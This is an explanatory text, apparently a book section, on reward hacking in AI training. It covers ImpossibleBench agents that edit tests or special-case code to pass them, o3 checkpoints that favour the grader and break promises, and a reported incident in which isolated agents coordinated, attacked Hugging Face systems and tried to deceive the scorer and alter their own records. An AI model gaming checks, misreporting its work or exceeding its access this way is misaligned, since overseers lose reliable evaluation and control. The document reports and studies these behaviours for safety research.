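Here $z$ is the amount of a trait in each attempt, $w$ is how strongly training favors that attempt, and a bar means an average. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and the grader gives them an average score of 0.6 and the others an average of 0.4. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its score, the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 60 percent, even if the grader does not check for flattery.

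In the study's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones, and these changes closely followed the equation. A trait that never appeared in any attempt couldn't spread.

Developers can also spoil a held-out test without training on it. If they build 20 versions of a model and release the one that scores best on the test, they have selected it partly for luck. To get an unbiased score, they would need a test that influences neither the training nor the choice of version.

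### Hiding tests from coding agents

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied how AI agents behave when they can see the tests used to judge their work. They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that returns 4, while the test accepts only 5. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed must have disobeyed the instructions.

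The benchmark includes 349 repair jobs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each with two kinds of contradiction. The agents could read and edit the tests but had instructions not to change them. GPT-5, one of the leading models of the time, cheated on 76 percent of the repair jobs when one test had the wrong answer, but on only 2.9 percent of the contest problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

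When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating on the repair jobs fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. One likely reason is that tests contain useful information. A programmer may learn from them exactly what a vague request means, just as a qualified loan applicant learns from a published cutoff what score to aim for.

Giving agents read-only access to the tests was a compromise. They did as well on the solvable tasks as with full access, but could no longer pass by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied heavily on editing them. It didn't stop agents from writing code to suit the tests they had read.

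Several other changes reduced cheating without hiding anything. The table shows the results for tasks with two tests that contradicted each other.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, repair jobs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, repair jobs | 55% | 50% |
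| An option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5, repair jobs | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | o3, repair jobs | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the agents to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The option to ask for help ended the task as soon as an agent used it. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the OpenAI models.

Feedback had the opposite effect. Allowing several submissions, with a report on the failed tests after each, raised the average success rate on solvable repair jobs from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33 to 38 percent. This is a small version of the leaderboard problem, since the agent can use each report to improve its work and to learn more about the test.

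Zhong and colleagues also used other AI models to look for cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the repair jobs. If a check caught cheating only half the time, the developer in the auditing example would have to check more than 28 percent of attempts instead of 14 percent.

The hidden-test result is strong evidence that secrecy prevents some kinds of cheating, but part of the effect is almost automatic. An agent can't edit a test it can't reach, and code that follows the instructions will fail a test that contradicts them. The experiment counted successful cheating, which may have fallen more than the tendency to cheat. It also hid the tests from models that were already trained, so it doesn't show whether a model trained with hidden tests would learn to cheat less.

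### Learning to please the grader

A model may do well on many different tests because it has learned either to do what people want or to work out what the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

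Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

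$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is what the grader prefers, $D$ is what the users or developers prefer, and $\neg f$ is the opposite style. If one copy uses the style 80 percent of the time because of the grader's preference, and the other uses it 30 percent of the time because of the users' preference, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor.

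Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become better at learning from the documents.

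Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without it. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other they said the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
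|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise nearly every time when its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even if they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The possibility of a hidden honesty check might therefore improve such a model's behavior, as hidden patrols deter speeding. But this would work only where the model had learned to expect a check. If it learned that nobody graded honesty in some kinds of work, it might break its promises there.

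Training models to cheat on coding tests made them follow the grader more in general. On a choice of coding style unrelated to the cheating, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 points in another.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of an increase comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results on the other two were mixed. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The released version of o3 had safety training, so these figures don't describe how it behaved.

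Hidden grading doesn't stop a model from responding to clues about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give an example in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Their longer paper reports that versions of o3 sometimes searched for the grading program and read it. It also cites a 2026 evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, used its early submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests.

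Clues may also reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has already affected the results of some evaluations of how well models follow their developers' intentions. Such evaluations have the same weakness as pollution monitoring on a public schedule, because good behavior during the test may not continue afterward.

### Why variety may backfire

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied tasks, so that a trick that works on one test fails on others. But varied training may encourage the general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards, because that strategy works on all of the tests.

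Suppose each round of training makes any strategy that was useful in that round 1 percent more common. At the start, a trick for one kind of task is 100 times as common as the general strategy of pleasing the grader. If the developer spends 600 rounds on that kind of task, both strategies are useful every time, so the trick remains 100 times as common. If the developer divides the 600 rounds among 100 kinds of task, each trick is useful in only six rounds and becomes about 6 percent more common. The general strategy is useful in all 600 and becomes about 390 times as common as it was at the start, which puts it well ahead of the trick.

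In a toy mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many settings, including reward-seeking.

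Even if the prediction is right, varied training could produce a model that does what users ask instead of one that aims only for a high grade. Both are general strategies, so variety favors both. They earn different rewards only when the grade doesn't match what the user asked for. If the grader is wrong on 5 percent of tasks, a model that aims for a high grade can score well on all of them, while one that does what users ask loses reward on that 5 percent. Better graders would remove this advantage, but adding more tasks with the same share of grading mistakes wouldn't.

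Højmark and colleagues add that more variety may not remove reward-seeking once it has appeared, because a model that correctly infers each new grader's criteria gets the same high reward as one that does the right thing for its own sake. This also limits how much randomly replacing measures can help, since a general skill at working out what is being measured stays useful after each change.

### When the scoring becomes the target

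In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, not at stealing answers. (METR is an organization that evaluates AI models.)

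The agents didn't know exactly how OpenAI would score them. They soon had a shortcut to the answers their tasks required, but they expected the scorer to check how they got their answers and reject any obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The possibility of one seems to have discouraged the simplest form of cheating, but many agents worked on understanding or deceiving the scorer instead. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work.

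Cooperation among the agents made secrecy less effective. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would reveal information about the scoring. They shared what they learned, which could help hundreds of others.

The incident doesn't show that hidden scoring caused the attack, because there was no comparison group that knew the scoring rules. METR also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training. It relied heavily on AI models to read the records, and those models often made mistakes.

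Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they could not have passed honestly even if the scoring rules had been published. Giving them a way to report a broken task might have helped more, as it did for GPT-5 and o3 in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.
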